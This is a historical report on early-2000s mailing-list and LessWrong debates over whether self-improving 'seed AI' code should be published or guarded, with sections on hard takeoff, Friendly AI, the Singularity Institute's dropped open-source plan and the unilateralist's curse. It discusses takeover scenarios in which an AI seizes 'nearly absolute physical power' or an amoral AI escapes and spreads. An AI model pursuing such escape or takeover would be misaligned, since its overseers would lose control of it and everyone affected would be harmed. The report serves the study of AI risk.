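# Early arguments about keeping advanced AI code from careless researchers, companies and thieves

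## What was there to steal, and who worried about it?

From about 2000, a small group of programmers, philosophers and futurists argued on the internet about who should hold the source code of an advanced artificial intelligence. Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer carries out; anyone with a copy can run the program, change it and pass it on. They thought that someone might, perhaps within ten years, write a program that could do all the kinds of intellectual work people do. Such a program is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also thought that it might improve itself until nobody could control it. Some concluded that one careful team should keep the code to itself. Others thought that a secret AI was more dangerous and wanted everybody to have the code.

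### Seed AI and hard takeoff

The worry about stolen code makes sense only in light of two ideas of the period. One was the *seed AI*, an AI designed to improve its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, coined the term, according to LessWrong's *Seed AI*. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a program "initially dumber than human" that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence for the next redesign, and so on until it passes human ability. (The Singularity here means the creation of an intelligence greater than ours.) A seed AI might therefore do nothing impressive when somebody copied it, and its value would lie in what it could become.

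In a *hard takeoff*, an AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability too quickly for outsiders to respond. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, put the time at days or hours. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one in which the AI improves itself over years or decades. That would leave time for rivals to catch up and governments to act.

In rough outline, Yudkowsky's scenario begins with a single seed AI becoming superintelligent through repeated self-improvement. It then develops nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, as fast as the physical steps allow. From then on it has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thought this was both the most likely course of events and the right one to plan for. If he was right, the first such AI's goals would determine what happens to everyone, and a person who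 started it a month before the competition would have made that decision for the rest of us.

Much depended on this untested chain of reasoning, and people on the same mailing lists noticed. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and a regular on one of the lists, allowed that self-improving AI might level off early. One possibility in Sandberg (2003), *Is this safe/prudent?*, is an AI that changes the whole world economy but comes nowhere near omnipotence.

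Yudkowsky, and later his institute, used *Friendly AI* to mean AI whose goals stay good for people as it improves itself. He expected the work of keeping those goals good to take at most a tenth of the programming hours that the rest of the AI would need, though it might demand much deeper understanding. He saw this as good news because it implied that a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. But someone with a copy of the rest of the code could also leave this part out and run the AI anyway. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that a single unfriendly AI could do severe damage even in a world with millions of friendly ones.

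### The people

Yudkowsky and a few supporters founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. People now know it mostly for its warnings, but it began as a project to build a seed AI. It had inherited a plan to publish the code but had dropped it by the spring of 2001.

Most of the early debate took place on two email lists. The Extropians list was older and broader, and served transhumanists, people who hope that technology will lift the limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky ran the other, SL4, for people who already took the Singularity seriously. Its name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he devised for how startling an idea about the future is. The same people used both lists. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, sent Extropians readers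 to the SL4 archive for recent discussions on "creating an open source seed AI" (open source code is published so that anyone may read, run and change it). From 2009 much of the argument moved to LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky helped to start.

Ben Goertzel led Novamente, the best-staffed attempt at a seed AI by anyone on SL4. He had been chief technology officer of Webmind, a company whose AI team reached 45 people before the money ran out in April 2001, and he now had a team of eight. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, persistently criticized the institute and argued for open designs under public oversight.

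The people in this debate belonged to a small circle. Goertzel supplied a glowing quotation for the front of Yudkowsky's book-length document on Friendly AI. Goertzel (2002), in *New Novamente team members sought*, named Yudkowsky, Peter Voss and Shane Legg as list members working in roughly the same direction as he was, and added that his project was considerably further along than theirs. (Legg later co-founded DeepMind.) So several of the people who discussed whether others could be trusted with such code were trying to write it themselves. This is relevant whenever one of them concludes that a small, trustworthy team should build advanced AI first, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

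### What "the code" meant

Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would need a great deal of brilliant design, written by hand by programmers. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would produce a mind. His planned first version, Chrystalyn, was to consist largely of functions that programmers would write in Python, an ordinary programming language, each with a meaning that another programmer could understand by reading the code. Modules for particular subjects, such as the analysis of cash flow or computer programs, would plug into this core.

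Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It consisted mostly of rules of thumb, stored as snippets of code, and some of the rules rewrote other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. Lenat did not release the source. Yudkowsky guessed that if he had, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. The published papers were apparently a poor substitute. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a later LessWrong post, complains that a programmer can't even tell from the introductory paper what the main loop looks like. This is weak evidence that the code needed guarding more than the ideas did, since programmers may also have left Eurisko alone because they doubted it would lead to anything useful.

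Novamente gives a better picture of what a thief would have found. In February 2002, by Goertzel's account, the project had an unpublished 300-page manuscript with the mathematical design, detailed software plans for many components, and C and C++ code that covered about a fifth of the system and ran only on Linux. All of this would presumably have fitted on a compact disc. A recruit signed a nondisclosure agreement before seeing the design, read for a couple of months, and completed a small trial task before getting access to the code. Goertzel kept the project closed because of funding and workload, and did not mention safety.

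The thief probably could not have done much with the disc. Over the previous year, several willing newcomers had tried to join the team with its members' help, and Goertzel reported that one had "partly succeeded". He thought nobody outside the project knew enough even to judge the design. Half-built AI code seems to be worth little without the people who wrote it. The fear of theft makes full sense only for a finished seed AI, which a thief would just have to start.

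Nobody in the debate had an advanced AI program to steal. Yudkowsky described Chrystalyn as "simply an idea" and had no final design for Flare, the programming language that later versions were to use. Goertzel's system could do some interesting data mining, but not much that he would have called real AI. Without a working program, no one could check how much hardware it would need, how fast it would improve, or whether a stranger could run it.

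### Why one leak looked final

Hardware was the part that people thought they could forecast. Under the 1999 plan, Yudkowsky expected to run the final program on rented supercomputers, at considerable cost. But in March 2001 he estimated that a single chip did about a billion operations a second and that this figure doubled every couple of years. He argued that more computing power also lowers the skill needed to build an AI, because brute force can substitute for insight. He therefore expected AI to come within reach of nations that ignored any ban, then of smaller factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Bradbury (2002), in *SECURITY: Kaaza*, worried about rogue AIs developing on private distributed-computing networks, in which many ordinary home computers share the work.

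Whether a leak matters depends on how hard it is to start a self-improving "seed" AI, and Sandberg put this more clearly than anyone else in the early exchanges. Assuming rapid self-improvement is possible, he asked whether it has a high "complexity threshold" or only requires finding the right seed. If the threshold is high, only an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project will succeed. Amateurs are then no danger, and spreading the source makes little difference, except that informed outsiders can criticise it. If the threshold is low, a small group with enough brains or luck can succeed, large projects have an advantage but no guarantee, and every extra copy of the source gives somebody another chance to launch a seed. In both cases he expected a "first come, first win" contest that encourages arms races. He attributed the low-threshold view to Yudkowsky and did not adopt it, but said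 he would be "seriously worried" if he believed it.

On the low-threshold view, a single leak looked impossible to recover from. The owner of stolen code can't get it back, since the thief may have made any number of copies. A copy that is useless on this year's computers may run on those of five years later. Once somebody runs it, a hard takeoff leaves no time to notice the mistake and correct it. The argument needs each of these steps, though. If takeoff is soft, the thief's head start is bad, but the original team and everyone else can still respond. And if running the AI takes a machine only a government can afford, most people who might get hold of the code couldn't use it, and the guards could concentrate on the few who could.

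The assumption persisted after the mailing lists. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* later considered scenarios in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Conditions that would make this likely include progress that depends more on software than on computing power, fast growth in the computing power available to individuals, and organisations that cannot keep software secret for long, whether because of poor security or because someone extorts the information from researchers.

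Today the main thing to protect is a different kind of file, the *model weights*. A modern AI system is a neural network that gets its abilities from training rather than from hand-written code. Its developers write a training program, which runs on a large computing cluster and adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the weights, until the network performs well. One of the main questions in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), a podcast interview with a security researcher, is how to prevent the weights of powerful AIs from being leaked or stolen.

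Weights fit the old fear better than the old code did in one respect, because they are a finished product and whoever copies them avoids paying for the training cluster. They fit it worse in two others. A programmer could have read a hand-written seed AI and learned how to build the next one, but nobody can read a design off a list of weights. A stolen model also has only the abilities it had when it was taken, and the thief needs his own cluster to train a better one, whereas the early writers expected a stolen seed AI to improve itself.

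Attackers also have far more ways to get in than they did when Goertzel had eight people and one code repository to look after. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* uses OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as its example. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. Each developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the models, and the code usually runs on cloud infrastructure. An attacker might also find a flaw in the Linux kernel, which is one component among many and has over 20 million lines of code.

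### Three kinds of holder

The fears about who might get the code fall roughly under three headings: ignorance, commercial interest and malice. This report uses the headings for convenience, and they are not a formula from the period. Sandberg came fairly close to them when he imagined various actors all trying to build seed AI at once, but he grouped the actors by resources rather than motive, and a state could belong under any of the three headings.

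The ignorant holder is a capable, well-meaning programmer who can get the AI running but does not see why its goals need special work. In 1999 Yudkowsky was not much worried about such people. He wrote that anyone able to build part of his design unaided was "bright enough to do their own navigation". By 2001 he had qualified that view, arguing that cheap computing makes it easier to build an AI but does not obviously make it easier to build a friendly one. Sooner or later, then, an AI will be built by people who are not able to make it friendly. The natural remedy is to teach such people. If that fails, one can keep the code from them until they learn.

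A company has money, skilled staff and perhaps no wish to hurt anyone. It wants profit or control, and it may understand the danger but still hurry because a competitor is close behind. Explaining the risk again will probably not change much, and keeping one's own code locked up does not stop a company from writing its own. Regulation, an agreement among rivals, or terms on who may own and use the system might work, because they would change the company's incentives or legal position.

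Teaching and incentives are not much use against someone who wants to do harm. Such a person may have little skill and need only a working copy of the code, or may have the backing of a government's intelligence service. The remaining defense is ordinary security: locks, encryption, careful hiring, and few people with access.

These remedies conflict, because teaching requires publishing information that security requires keeping secret. The Singularity Institute tried to compromise by dropping its plan to publish the AI while spreading its theory of how to make one friendly as widely as it could.

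## Why did the Singularity Institute drop its plan to publish the code?

In an email of 1 January, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to develop AI as open source and use it to start an AI industry. He hoped to reach the Singularity by 2010. Less than sixteen months later, he had given up on publishing the AI's code. The explanations he gave in April and July 2001 concern staffing and programming, and do not mention what a stranger might do with a copy of the code.

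### A thousand volunteers

Yudkowsky thought he was in a race with nanotechnology. He expected it to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted an AI smarter than people to exist first so that it could prevent this. He put the deadline at 2010, though he would have preferred 2005. He doubted that any single project had the resources to write a whole mind in that time. He thought it would use them all up on a few simple algorithms and the tools for writing them.

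His model was the World Wide Web, where a few people had designed the basic protocols and everyone else had written the pages. A small group would lead the design of Aicore, the central architecture of the AI, with help from volunteers. Companies and other programmers would then write modules for it. He expected companies to join because Aicore would make software cheaper to write and debug, and he put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States. Later versions would also share what they learned, so a useful trick found by a word processor in one office could be passed to others through a "Planetary AI Pool".

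Open source appealed to him because it could get a lot of work done with very little money. He argued that a good enough idea attracts more programmers to an open project, whereas a closed project has to use paid staff to carry out each new idea, so good ideas use up its resources. Outsiders would also find bugs and sometimes think of a better design. He rejected venture capital partly because an investor would probably insist on owning the architecture, which would leave the project with ten full-time developers "instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers".

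He guessed that the first Aicore would need two or three years before it did anything impressive, and at least four before it had many users. That left six years for everything else, including Elisson, the seed AI proper, which he thought might need a centralized team. When Elisson looked ready, the institute would rent the best supercomputer available for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. It would keep the run secret, though not the code, because he feared that the public or politicians would interfere.

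Yudkowsky also wanted openness to protect the programmers from their own board. In what he called his "nightmare scenario", the seed AI is almost ready and the funders on the board lose their nerve or demand unworkable changes to its design. If the source code is open, the engineers can threaten to leave and start a new institute with it. He also wanted the institute to publish its accounts and salaries, and to let departing staff take internal information such as contact lists. The plan's last defense against bad management was therefore that an engineer could leave with a nearly finished seed AI, which anyone guarding against theft would regard as a catastrophe.

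### Security against governments

Most of the plan's security measures were meant to keep governments from stopping the project. Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly to the Singularity and some politicians to try to regulate AI. He therefore recommended keeping backups in several offshore locations so that nobody could prevent the project from moving its work abroad, perhaps to Australia or, if necessary, China. He saw a slight chance that legislators would drop a ban once they understood that it would only send the industry overseas.

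If a complete ban came anyway, the project should be able to go underground. Volunteers would stop working through a public central site and submit their code anonymously, encrypted with the widely used program PGP. Yudkowsky had also given up an earlier idea of running the final program across many computers on the internet, largely because it would have been a tempting target for regulation and protest.

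These measures would have made the code very hard to contain. Copies would have existed in several countries, and nobody could have traced the people working on them. If the program had turned out to be dangerous, neither the institute nor any authority could have recalled it. Yudkowsky did propose digital signatures for modules that programmers abroad might contribute. A signature lets a user check that a file is the approved, unaltered version, but it does not stop anyone from running a different one.

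Yudkowsky did plan precautions against what the AI itself might do. He wanted the second major release, Aicore Two, to have an interim goal system, because he expected self-improving programs to be interacting all over the world by then. The next release, Aicore Three, was to have almost all the precautions he would want in a real AI. But anyone could have removed them from an open program, and he understood that the institute could do little about that. He wrote that if it tried to dictate the project's direction, other programmers might take the code and start a rival version. He hoped to keep them by offering the best software. So the precautions would have worked only as long as everyone with a powerful enough computer preferred the official release. He seems to have found that acceptable partly because he still believed, in 1999, that people able to build such an AI would also be careful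 with it.

In one passage of the plan, Yudkowsky comes close to the later worry. He thought a world in which nearly all software has become AI could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology". He declined to list the possible disasters, since doing so in public would not necessarily help, but he still planned to publish the program that might cause them. He did not conclude that anyone should restrict the technology, because he believed that "attempting to suppress a technology only inflicts more damage". He thought the institute should merely avoid hurrying this development along.

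### The reversal

In a note he later added to the top of the plan, Yudkowsky declared much of it obsolete "since the creation of the Singularity Institute in July 2000". At that point, the institute did not intend to use open-source development. A private research team would design a seed AI in three stages, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which suggested that the job might take fewer resources than he had thought.

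The note does not give the date of the decision, but the page was last modified on 25 April 2001, so the change came in the nine or so months before that. On 19 April, Brian Atkins, a director of the institute, had warned readers that any of Yudkowsky's older documents not updated since the previous autumn was "most definitely out of date". This would fit a change of strategy in the autumn or winter of 2000.

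Yudkowsky kept the open-source plan as a "valid fallback" in case seed AI proved harder than he now expected. He probably would not have kept it if he had come to think publication was too dangerous. Sandberg later pointed out that leaks matter little if the complexity threshold is high, which could justify the fallback on safety grounds, but Yudkowsky did not make that argument in the note. He had wanted a thousand volunteers because he thought he needed them, and now he thought he might manage without them.

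### Adrian Tymes asks for everything

Some of the people Yudkowsky might have recruited were unhappy about how little he had released. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) profiled him in the technology magazine *Wired* on 19 April 2001. A copy reached the Extropians list the same day, and several members replied that they would take the project seriously when they saw running code.

Adrian Tymes, one of these sceptics, had offered many months earlier to help write Flare, the planned programming language. Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for the notes, which never came. Tymes now argued that publishing everything, in enough detail for a stranger to build the system, was "a practical prerequisite" for getting it built, because one person working alone on something so complex would in practice never finish. He also thought that writing for strangers would force Yudkowsky to organise his own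 ideas, and that even incomplete notes would let everyone see what was missing.

As evidence, Tymes mentioned a calculator for plasma engines that he had once posted to the list. He noticed its flaws only after posting it, and by his own account nobody else found the error, or at least nobody told him. The example supports his point about writing things up more than his faith in outside help.

Tymes also had safety in mind, but he favoured openness because he feared the careful project would be too slow. He thought the publicity from *Wired* might bring in capable people, and that Yudkowsky had to give them the details quickly. Yudkowsky's response, he thought, could make the difference between a Singularity with Friendly AI around 2005–2010 and one with unfriendly AI in 2030 or later. He put the chance of this at a few percent at best.

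Yudkowsky answered 24 minutes later. He wrote that the institute had one full-time person, who had other priorities, mainly the work on Friendly AI. If he tried to get everything to everyone, he would burn out and finish nothing. He added that he could be quick when it mattered, and that he had dropped everything else and produced a paper with diagrams within about a week when Goertzel asked how to make Webmind's AI friendly.

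This did not satisfy Tymes, who had been volunteering to be the full-time person Flare needed. He replied that Yudkowsky would remain the only full-time worker until he let others help, and that Yudkowsky should post what he had and then mostly forget about it until somebody took it up. That night Atkins explained that the institute hoped to draft a specification for Flare over the summer and then hand it to a full-time manager, who might well be a volunteer. The institute no longer depended on Flare and planned to start coding the AI in Python late in 2001.

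Much of this quarrel was about a programming language rather than a finished AI. Still, Tymes had asked for all the development notes, and neither Yudkowsky nor Atkins objected that they might fall into the wrong hands. Another list member, Mitchell Porter, went further than Tymes. In a message that Tymes quoted, Porter told impatient programmers to start building their own seed AI from Yudkowsky's published design document. He thought the more people who did this the better, because it would make them more useful to a real team later.

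### Three engineering reasons

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on 12 July 2001. A list member who used the name Reason had asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers worked together on open-source software. Yudkowsky replied that the institute might open the development of some of its tools but that the AI itself was unsuitable, and he explained why:

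- Open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building. Linux, his example, was not the first version of Unix.
- Volunteers are hard to attract until there is running code that does something interesting, and a general AI might need a great deal of work before it did anything.
- Open source suits programmers who are loosely in step with one another, while an AI would probably need a very tightly knit team, especially at the start.

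Reason addressed these one by one. Any software project, open or not, needs a nearly complete high-level design, and people can divide up the work once that design exists. Volunteers will join a project that has a half-finished tool or a framework with obvious gaps to fill. A close team should do the early design, but in Reason's experience at least 80% of programming time goes into completing parts that somebody has already specified and prototyped. The institute could therefore design a framework, publish it and see who volunteered to write the components.

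This was close to what Yudkowsky had proposed in 1999. His open-source strategy had depended on the claim that a mind could be split into a core and many separate modules. By July 2001 he doubted that the work could be divided this way. In a second message, he wrote that everyone on the team would need "continuous creativity and deep understanding", and that the problem would grow as they tried to solve it. A part-time volunteer might write an isolated component, but would do so as a member of a "closed-source project".

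He said he had learned that AI was unsuitable for open source from reading Eric S. Raymond, the best-known advocate of the method. But he had already quoted Raymond at length in the 1999 plan to support opening the code. He had also seen at least some of the difficulties then. He had written that an AI would take a lot of work before it ran at all, and had suggested starting with Flare for that reason. The objections had probably not become much stronger since, but he now thought he needed less labour, so he no longer had to accept the drawbacks of relying on volunteers.

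All three reasons concern how to write the program, not whether to publish it. A tightly knit team can do all its own programming and still post the source code every month for others to read. Ruling that out as well would take a different argument, most obviously that publishing the code is dangerous. Yudkowsky had a chance to make that argument when Reason asked him whether part-time contributors could damage the institute's mission in any way. He can't have overlooked the subject, since he had published his book-length treatment of Friendly AI on 15 June, four weeks earlier. It is simpler to suppose that he meant what he said, and that a leak did not trouble him much while the institute had no AI, than that he had a worry he preferred not to discuss in public, though that is possible.

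### When danger became a reason

The first safety argument for keeping the code closed can't be dated. The SL4 discussion of an open-source seed AI that Arctic Fox recommended in April 2001 may already have included it. In better-documented exchanges over the next two years, people in the same circle worried about dangerous AI but did not conclude that the code should be kept closed.

In February 2002 Bradbury, the list member who had worried about rogue AIs on distributed networks, urged everyone to choose open-source software even if it did less. He said he knew of "no greater risk to humanity" than an amoral AI that escapes and spreads through closed-source programs. Yudkowsky agreed that open source helps against human attackers but doubted that it would make much difference against an AI. They were talking about ordinary software, and neither mentioned the AI's own code.

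In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI proposals he had made in 1997 and recognising how badly he had gone wrong. A person who concludes that his own designs were dangerous has good reason to worry about other people's. Safety may plausibly have become a reason to keep the code closed at that time, but this doesn't establish that it did.

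In August 2003 Sandberg discussed whether people who believed in seed AI should try to convince anyone else. He noted that as long as policymakers thought it unlikely, there would be no Manhattan Projects and no raids by the security services. Secrecy would therefore keep the government away and help the builders to be first. Yudkowsky had wanted secrecy for much the same reasons in 1999. Sandberg still counted "a popular open source initiative" among the ways to build a seed AI if the task turned out to need a huge effort.

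A commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 LessWrong post, made an explicit safety argument for withholding source code. The commenter was glad that Lenat had not published Eurisko's code and thought that rebuilding the program would not help humanity, because it would lead to AGI but not to Friendly AI. In the 1999 plan, Yudkowsky had mentioned the same missing code as a lost opportunity.

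## Why was a well-meaning researcher with a copy counted as a threat?

The commenter who was glad that Eurisko's code was unpublished was evidently Yudkowsky, since others in the thread refer to him by name. Ten years earlier, he had believed that anyone clever enough to build an AI could be trusted to steer it. Much of the later case for secrecy depends on whether he was right to abandon that belief.

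### Trusting the cleverest builder

The remark in the 1999 plan about people who could "do their own navigation" comes from a passage about poor imitations. Yudkowsky was reluctant to describe Flare in detail because he didn't want somebody to release a crippled version of it. He didn't have that worry about the AI, no matter what he posted on the web. He also doubted that a team could turn his outline into a working program without someone with a rare kind of talent. In effect, he relied on the difficulty of the work to keep out people who shouldn't be doing it.

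In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used this point to argue against regulation. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI. He thought a review board could help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. Even then, the board would impose its ideas on all the other projects.

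He pictured a graph with a line showing how intelligent somebody must be to create AI. The line begins far above human level and sinks slowly as computers improve. Below it is a row of peaks, which represent the best current projects. When the line touches the tallest peak, that project creates AI. The first people to succeed are therefore the most capable, and they must be very capable to succeed on slow hardware. Anyone who could build an AI that ran on a Pentium III, an ordinary desktop chip of the time, would be "vastly smarter than I am".

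Yudkowsky saw that this protection would wear off as the intelligence needed to build an AI kept falling, since Friendliness would get no easier. He also listed the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary separately from the intelligence needed to invent or apply a theory of it. He had therefore already allowed for a builder who could make an AI friendly but saw no reason to.

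The skill needed to write advanced AI code screens out less able people only among those who write it themselves. Someone who gets working code from the people who wrote it, or steals it, doesn't need that skill.

### How Yudkowsky lost that trust

The argument from competence assumed that a builder who understood the danger would act on it. Yudkowsky's first counterexample was himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that in 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but still had not told himself to stop. He compares this to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. He had written a near-book-length treatment of the danger without slowing down.

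Other AGI researchers disappointed Yudkowsky too. *Above-Average AI Scientists*, which he posted on 28 September 2008, recalls his meeting with a creationist who headed an AGI project. Before that, he had compared AGI researchers with an ideal and seen their failings as departures from it. Afterwards he tried to see them as they were, and decided that a creationist in such a job was not an anomaly.

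One creationist is weak evidence about a whole profession, and the profession could change. In *SEQ RERUN Above-Average AI Scientists*, a later discussion of the essay, a reader concluded more hopefully that if a breakthrough filled the field with people as able as Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, they might understand safety much better than researchers did in 2008. This would restore some of the 2001 belief, but only for people who build an AI themselves.

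By then, Yudkowsky had applied his new view to Goertzel, whom he knew well. On 22 December 2004, Goertzel (2004) told the SL4 list in *Artificial General Intelligence Research* that small consulting earnings were funding Novamente's AGI work far too slowly, and he drew attention to a fundraising drive. The next month, Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die", and that he would otherwise be working for Goertzel that instant. The source for these words is a later LessWrong comment that quotes them, and it isn't clear that he was responding to the appeal for money.

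Yudkowsky disagreed with Goertzel about how to make an AI moral, but he was not accusing him of malice. According to a summary of Goertzel's position in an email exchange with him, Goertzel thought it was unrealistic to work out elaborate theories of AI morality in advance. Programmers could start with an informal, intuitive theory and learn what they needed by raising a young AI. But if Yudkowsky was right about takeoff, they might discover a mistake in their theory only once the AI was too powerful to correct.

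The institute nevertheless made Goertzel its director of research, which puzzled readers who remembered the 2005 statement. When one of them asked about it on LessWrong, Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". Somebody then asked how much of this harmlessness came from sane thinking and how much from an inability to succeed. The answer, apparently also Yudkowsky's, was "Wholly perceived impotence." This explains why a copy mattered so much. If Goertzel was harmless only because he couldn't finish an AGI, then giving him finished code would have made him dangerous without changing his character.

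In a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky warned that the greatest danger of AI was people concluding too early that they understood it. He also argued that natural challenges are not matched to people's abilities. Tenth-century peasants could not have invented a cure for tuberculosis, but they still died of it. By the same reasoning, the best AI project in the world could still be nowhere near good enough.

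### What a copy passes on

The argument was that making a system capable is a separate job from making it safe. A well-meaning researcher who got a copy would have the capability, but not necessarily the safety or the understanding behind it. If he didn't see the danger, he would have no reason to add what was missing before running the system.

Two commenters on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* doubted that Friendliness could be solved separately from building an AGI. One, whom a reply addresses as Shane Legg, thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that such a project would be too slow to finish first. The other pointed out that an overflow error, in which a number outgrows the space reserved for it, might change the value an AI puts on cheesecake from 0.001 to 10⁵⁰. A robust solution would therefore have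 to cover the program and even the hardware, and by then one would have built an AGI.

Both may be right, yet the holder of a copy may be no less of a threat. They argue that nobody can finish the safety work without the rest of the AI, but the fear was that somebody would run the rest without the safety work. If Legg is right, the holder does have the advantage of a real design to study. Whether the holder uses the copy for that depends on the third step.

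A copy taken late enough can include the safety work, though the recipient can still remove that work. A leak is probably most dangerous when the program is nearly able to improve itself and its developers are holding it back because they don't trust its goals. Their reasons for waiting may be in their heads or in documents the recipient doesn't have.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes the pressures on an AGI researcher not to wait. Investors, the public and other researchers want to see code, so anyone who says "I'm not ready to write code" loses status. A researcher can easily imagine a headline saying that somebody else got there first, but Yudkowsky suspected that six billion deaths caused by the researcher's own mistake would not seem as real. He acknowledged that he was guessing at other people's thoughts, but he had once made the same excuses himself. Persuasion sometimes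 worked. He reports that he more or less convinced one would-be builder that a well-chosen test for an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds programs by trial and selection, would not be enough to make an AI friendly.

In the Eurisko thread, Yudkowsky applied all this to a small and rather innocent project. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* proposed an open-source version for everybody to play with. Yudkowsky objected that a friendly AI has to modify itself precisely, which requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying, something like today's probability theory and decision theory but more powerful. Eurisko just threw together whatever worked. He argued that it was a first step on a path that ends in disaster if people follow it far enough, though he didn't claim that Eurisko itself was close to dangerous.

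Somebody asked whether the distance between "ooh, cool" and "oh, shit" was really so short. The reply was that nobody knew how many pleasing results would come before the fatal one, so any program even slightly better than earlier self-modifying ones carried a noticeable risk. Even a well-meaning programmer would be encouraged by each success and unable to tell from it when to stop.

Other commenters found the fear absurd. One described a 2005 paper by leading researchers in which a simulated monkey learned to use a light switch and a bell in a five-by-five-square playroom, and he did not expect it to take over the world soon. Another compared ad hoc AI to attaching feathers to a machine and hoping it would fly. A third replied that trial and error had produced aeroplanes before there was much theory. The history of flight supports Yudkowsky's premise that people can get something to work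 before they understand it. It is a poorer guide to the danger, because a crashed aeroplane kills only the people in or under it and the next designer can learn from the wreck.

A more serious complaint, from one commenter, was that if ideas from a safe AI could help somebody build an unsafe one, then nobody should work on AI or even talk about it. To answer this, Yudkowsky needed an estimate of how much a given program would help, and for Eurisko he had only a guess.

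Somebody else called the approach security by obscurity and thought it better for the good people to be as well informed as the bad ones. But this assumes that the good people would know what to do with the information, and Yudkowsky no longer believed they would.

### Many holders and one launch

The argument about one careless person becomes much stronger when many people have the code, even if nearly all of them are careful. Yudkowsky illustrated this in *Creating Friendly AI* by imagining a solar system in which each new superintelligence set up its own domain. Most might be good, but a bad one would eventually appear, just as the ace of spades turns up if you "flip through a deck of cards long enough".

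In December 2010, a LessWrong commenter made the same point about open-source AGI. Publishing the code of a nearly finished system lets other people check it for errors, but it also lets them launch it. Many parties, rather than one, then decide separately whether the safeguards are good enough, and the hastiest decides for everybody by launching first. Some may also change the system's goals to suit themselves before they launch it.

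The risk of a mistaken launch grows quickly with the number of people who hold a copy. Suppose that launching would be a mistake and that each of n holders independently has a 5% chance of launching anyway. All of them hold back with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for one holder, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. To keep the total at 5% with fifty holders, each holder's chance would have to fall to about one in a thousand.

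Real holders would not decide independently, because they read the same papers and talk to one another. If they always reached the same verdict, fifty would be no more dangerous than one. For a case in between, suppose that one time in ten a persuasive but mistaken safety argument circulates, and each holder then has a 50% chance of believing it and launching. Otherwise nobody launches. Each holder's overall chance of launching is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of them launches never rises above 10%, however many holders there are.

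| Holders | Independent judgements | Shared mistake, one time in ten | Identical judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% | 5% |

Correlation between holders' judgements helps only if the typical holder is careful. If the whole field dismisses the danger, everyone may agree and each person's chance of launching may be a half or more, so even one copy is too many. Differences between holders make things worse. If nine people each have a 1% chance of launching and a tenth has a 90% chance, all deciding independently, the chance that at least one launches is 91%, nearly all of it due to the tenth person.

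The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Thomas Douglas later named this problem the unilateralist's curse, together with Anders Sandberg, whose threshold argument came up on the Extropians list. Their 2016 paper deals with people who all mean well. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

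In their model, an action has a true value V for everybody. Each person estimates V with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, each person has roughly a 5% chance of acting, as in the calculation above. When more people make estimates, the average stays close to −1 but the highest estimate rises, and a single estimate above zero is enough for somebody to act. Bidders at an auction have a similar problem, since the winner is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

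Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position show more restraint than they would if deciding alone. They can discuss their reasons, let the group decide, or require stronger evidence before they act. This is good advice for someone with a copy who treats the others' reluctance as evidence, but it probably helps less with the researcher Yudkowsky had in mind, who may think the others are timid or have read too much science fiction.

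### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

All these figures rest on the assumption that launching would be a mistake. Goertzel challenged it in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (29 October 2010). He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related subjects without finding a clear argument for the assumption, so he put one together himself. In his version, an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff. It will then probably become a superhuman system that doesn't keep people happy or even keep them around, because the vast majority of possible minds are like that and human values are complex and fragile. Goertzel thought this argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them.

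The step from possible minds to actual ones is the easiest to attack. Programmers build a design they partly understand, test it and, on Goertzel's plan, raise it among people, rather than picking a mind at random. The share of bad minds among all possible ones is therefore weak evidence of the share among those people would build. The institute could answer that if human values are fragile, a design that nearly captures them may still be disastrous. Nobody knew how close a design had to come to avoid disaster, and neither side had an AGI to test.

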